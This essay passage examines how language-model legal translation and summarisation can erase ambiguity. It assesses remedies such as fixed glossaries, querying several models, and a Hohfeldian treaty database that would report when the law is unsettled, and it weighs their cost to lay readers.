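A fixed glossary requires the model to translate a term the same way every time. The Hong Kong system *TransLaw* uses a legal glossary. Ten certified legal translators rated its output on a scale from 0 to 10, and it scored best for accuracy of legal meaning. The result is encouraging for terminology, but the glossary was one of many components, and the ratings did not measure whether the translations preserved ambiguity.

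A glossary preserves ambiguity only if its entries do. Pairing "without undue delay" with *sans retard injustifié* keeps the standard open in every document, but pairing *responsabilité* with "liability" narrows the term every time, and the consistency makes that choice look official. A glossary also can't help when the ambiguity lies in an article, a pronoun or which nouns an adjective modifies.

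Another remedy is to ask the model for alternative readings. Repeating the question is not enough to find them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put each of their 500 questions to three models 20 times, with settings chosen to make the answers as predictable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the questions, even though each had divided a panel of judges. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once on 43% of the 500 questions, and Gemini 1.5 did so on 50%. A legal expert who compared some of the contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how much weight they gave each argument.

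A consistent or well-argued answer does not show that the law is settled. Asking several models may reveal more than asking one repeatedly, because each pair of the three models tested disagreed in 21% to 30% of comparisons. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, which would make repetition even less informative.

Asking for the best case on each side is more promising. The o1 model wrote such arguments for all 500 questions, but only after the researchers told it that there were two sides. Without that information, models have been poor at listing the meanings of ambiguous sentences, and a model told to find alternatives may invent them, which the controls would reveal. A general request for accuracy is not a substitute, because it backfired in the largest study of summaries.

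### Formal irresolution

The most ambitious remedy is a system that can report that the law gives no settled answer. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) calls this *formal irresolution*. The paper examines three treaties whose rules overlap when someone collects genetic material from marine life: the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ).

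The proposal is based on an earlier experiment, *A Hohfeldian Knowledge Base for LLM-Assisted Legal Information Retrieval* (2025). Experts annotated 377 provisions from the treaties using jurist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme, which divides words with several meanings, such as "right", into eight legal positions, including claim-right, duty and power. Each entry records who holds the position, what it is and whom it affects. For example, one BBNJ provision becomes a duty on the treaty's parties to ensure that genetic material and its sequence data go into public repositories, with a matching claim-right for "stakeholders".

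Four language models then had to find the relevant entries for 15 factual scenarios, and the researchers compared the results with experts' answers. The best model found 53% of the relevant entries (a recall of 0.53), and 77% of the entries it returned were relevant (a precision of 0.77).

Nanda and colleagues propose that a system built on such a database should give three kinds of output. They illustrate these outputs with a case in which researchers collect marine samples both inside and beyond a coastal state's waters, relying on an Indigenous community's knowledge, and a company then develops a product from the published data.

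- A determinate answer, where the provisions agree. BBNJ clearly requires its parties to notify a central clearing house before collection.
- A presentation of competing obligations, where they don't. The Nagoya Protocol requires the sharing of benefits with the community, but it does not cover traditional knowledge about resources from beyond national waters, and BBNJ leaves the relationship between the two regimes unresolved.
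- An acknowledgement that the answer may be incomplete, for instance because a provision that the system found refers to one that it did not find.

They argue that this is an ethical duty as well as good design. Small island states and Indigenous communities often lack lawyers who could tell them that an answer is contestable, so a system that silently picks one reading may hide the one that favours them. The argument is persuasive and applies equally to a translated treaty.

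The experiment does not test the remedy. It measured whether models can find provisions, not whether a system can tell settled questions from contested ones, and the three outputs are only a worked illustration. The low recall is also a serious obstacle, because a system must find both conflicting provisions to report a conflict. If it finds each independently with a probability of 0.53, it finds both only 28% of the time. In many other cases it would find one provision and present a contested question as settled. The real figure could be lower than 28%, because the missed provisions were mainly benefit-sharing duties with overlapping conditions, where the treaties interact most. The proposed check of cross-references would catch some of the gaps, but only where one provision cites the other.

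The approach also suits conflicts between provisions better than open terms within a single provision. Somebody has to turn each provision into a database entry, and Nanda and colleagues explain that the entry makes explicit what the treaty leaves implicit. If the treaty does not say who is owed a duty, an expert who fills in that detail makes an interpretive choice before any model reads the entry. The database would need a way to record more than one party who might be owed the duty, or to mark that party's identity as disputed.

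### The cost to lay readers

Every remedy makes the text longer or less definite, and the people who most need a summary are often the least able to use a list of competing readings. Repeating a vague term without explaining it does little to help them, as Dewri complained, and telling someone who goes to court without a lawyer that the authorities conflict may help even less.

For the reporting clause, the silent version takes 11 words: "Operators must report serious incidents to the authority within 24 hours." A version that keeps the standard and still helps takes about 40:

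> Operators must report serious incidents to the authority "without undue delay". The law does not specify a number of hours. Making the plant safe may excuse a delay, but forgetting to report does not. The authority first decides whether a delay was undue, and a court can overrule it.

Making a clause nearly four times as long is reasonable if it can lead to a fine, but not for all 1,000 clauses of a code. To test whether the longer version is worth using for a given clause, two panels of lay readers could each read one version and answer questions about it, with "it depends" among the possible answers. The longer version should help readers recognize that a 30-hour delay might be lawful. If it also makes them unsure about an operator who forgot for a month, the extra length is harmful.
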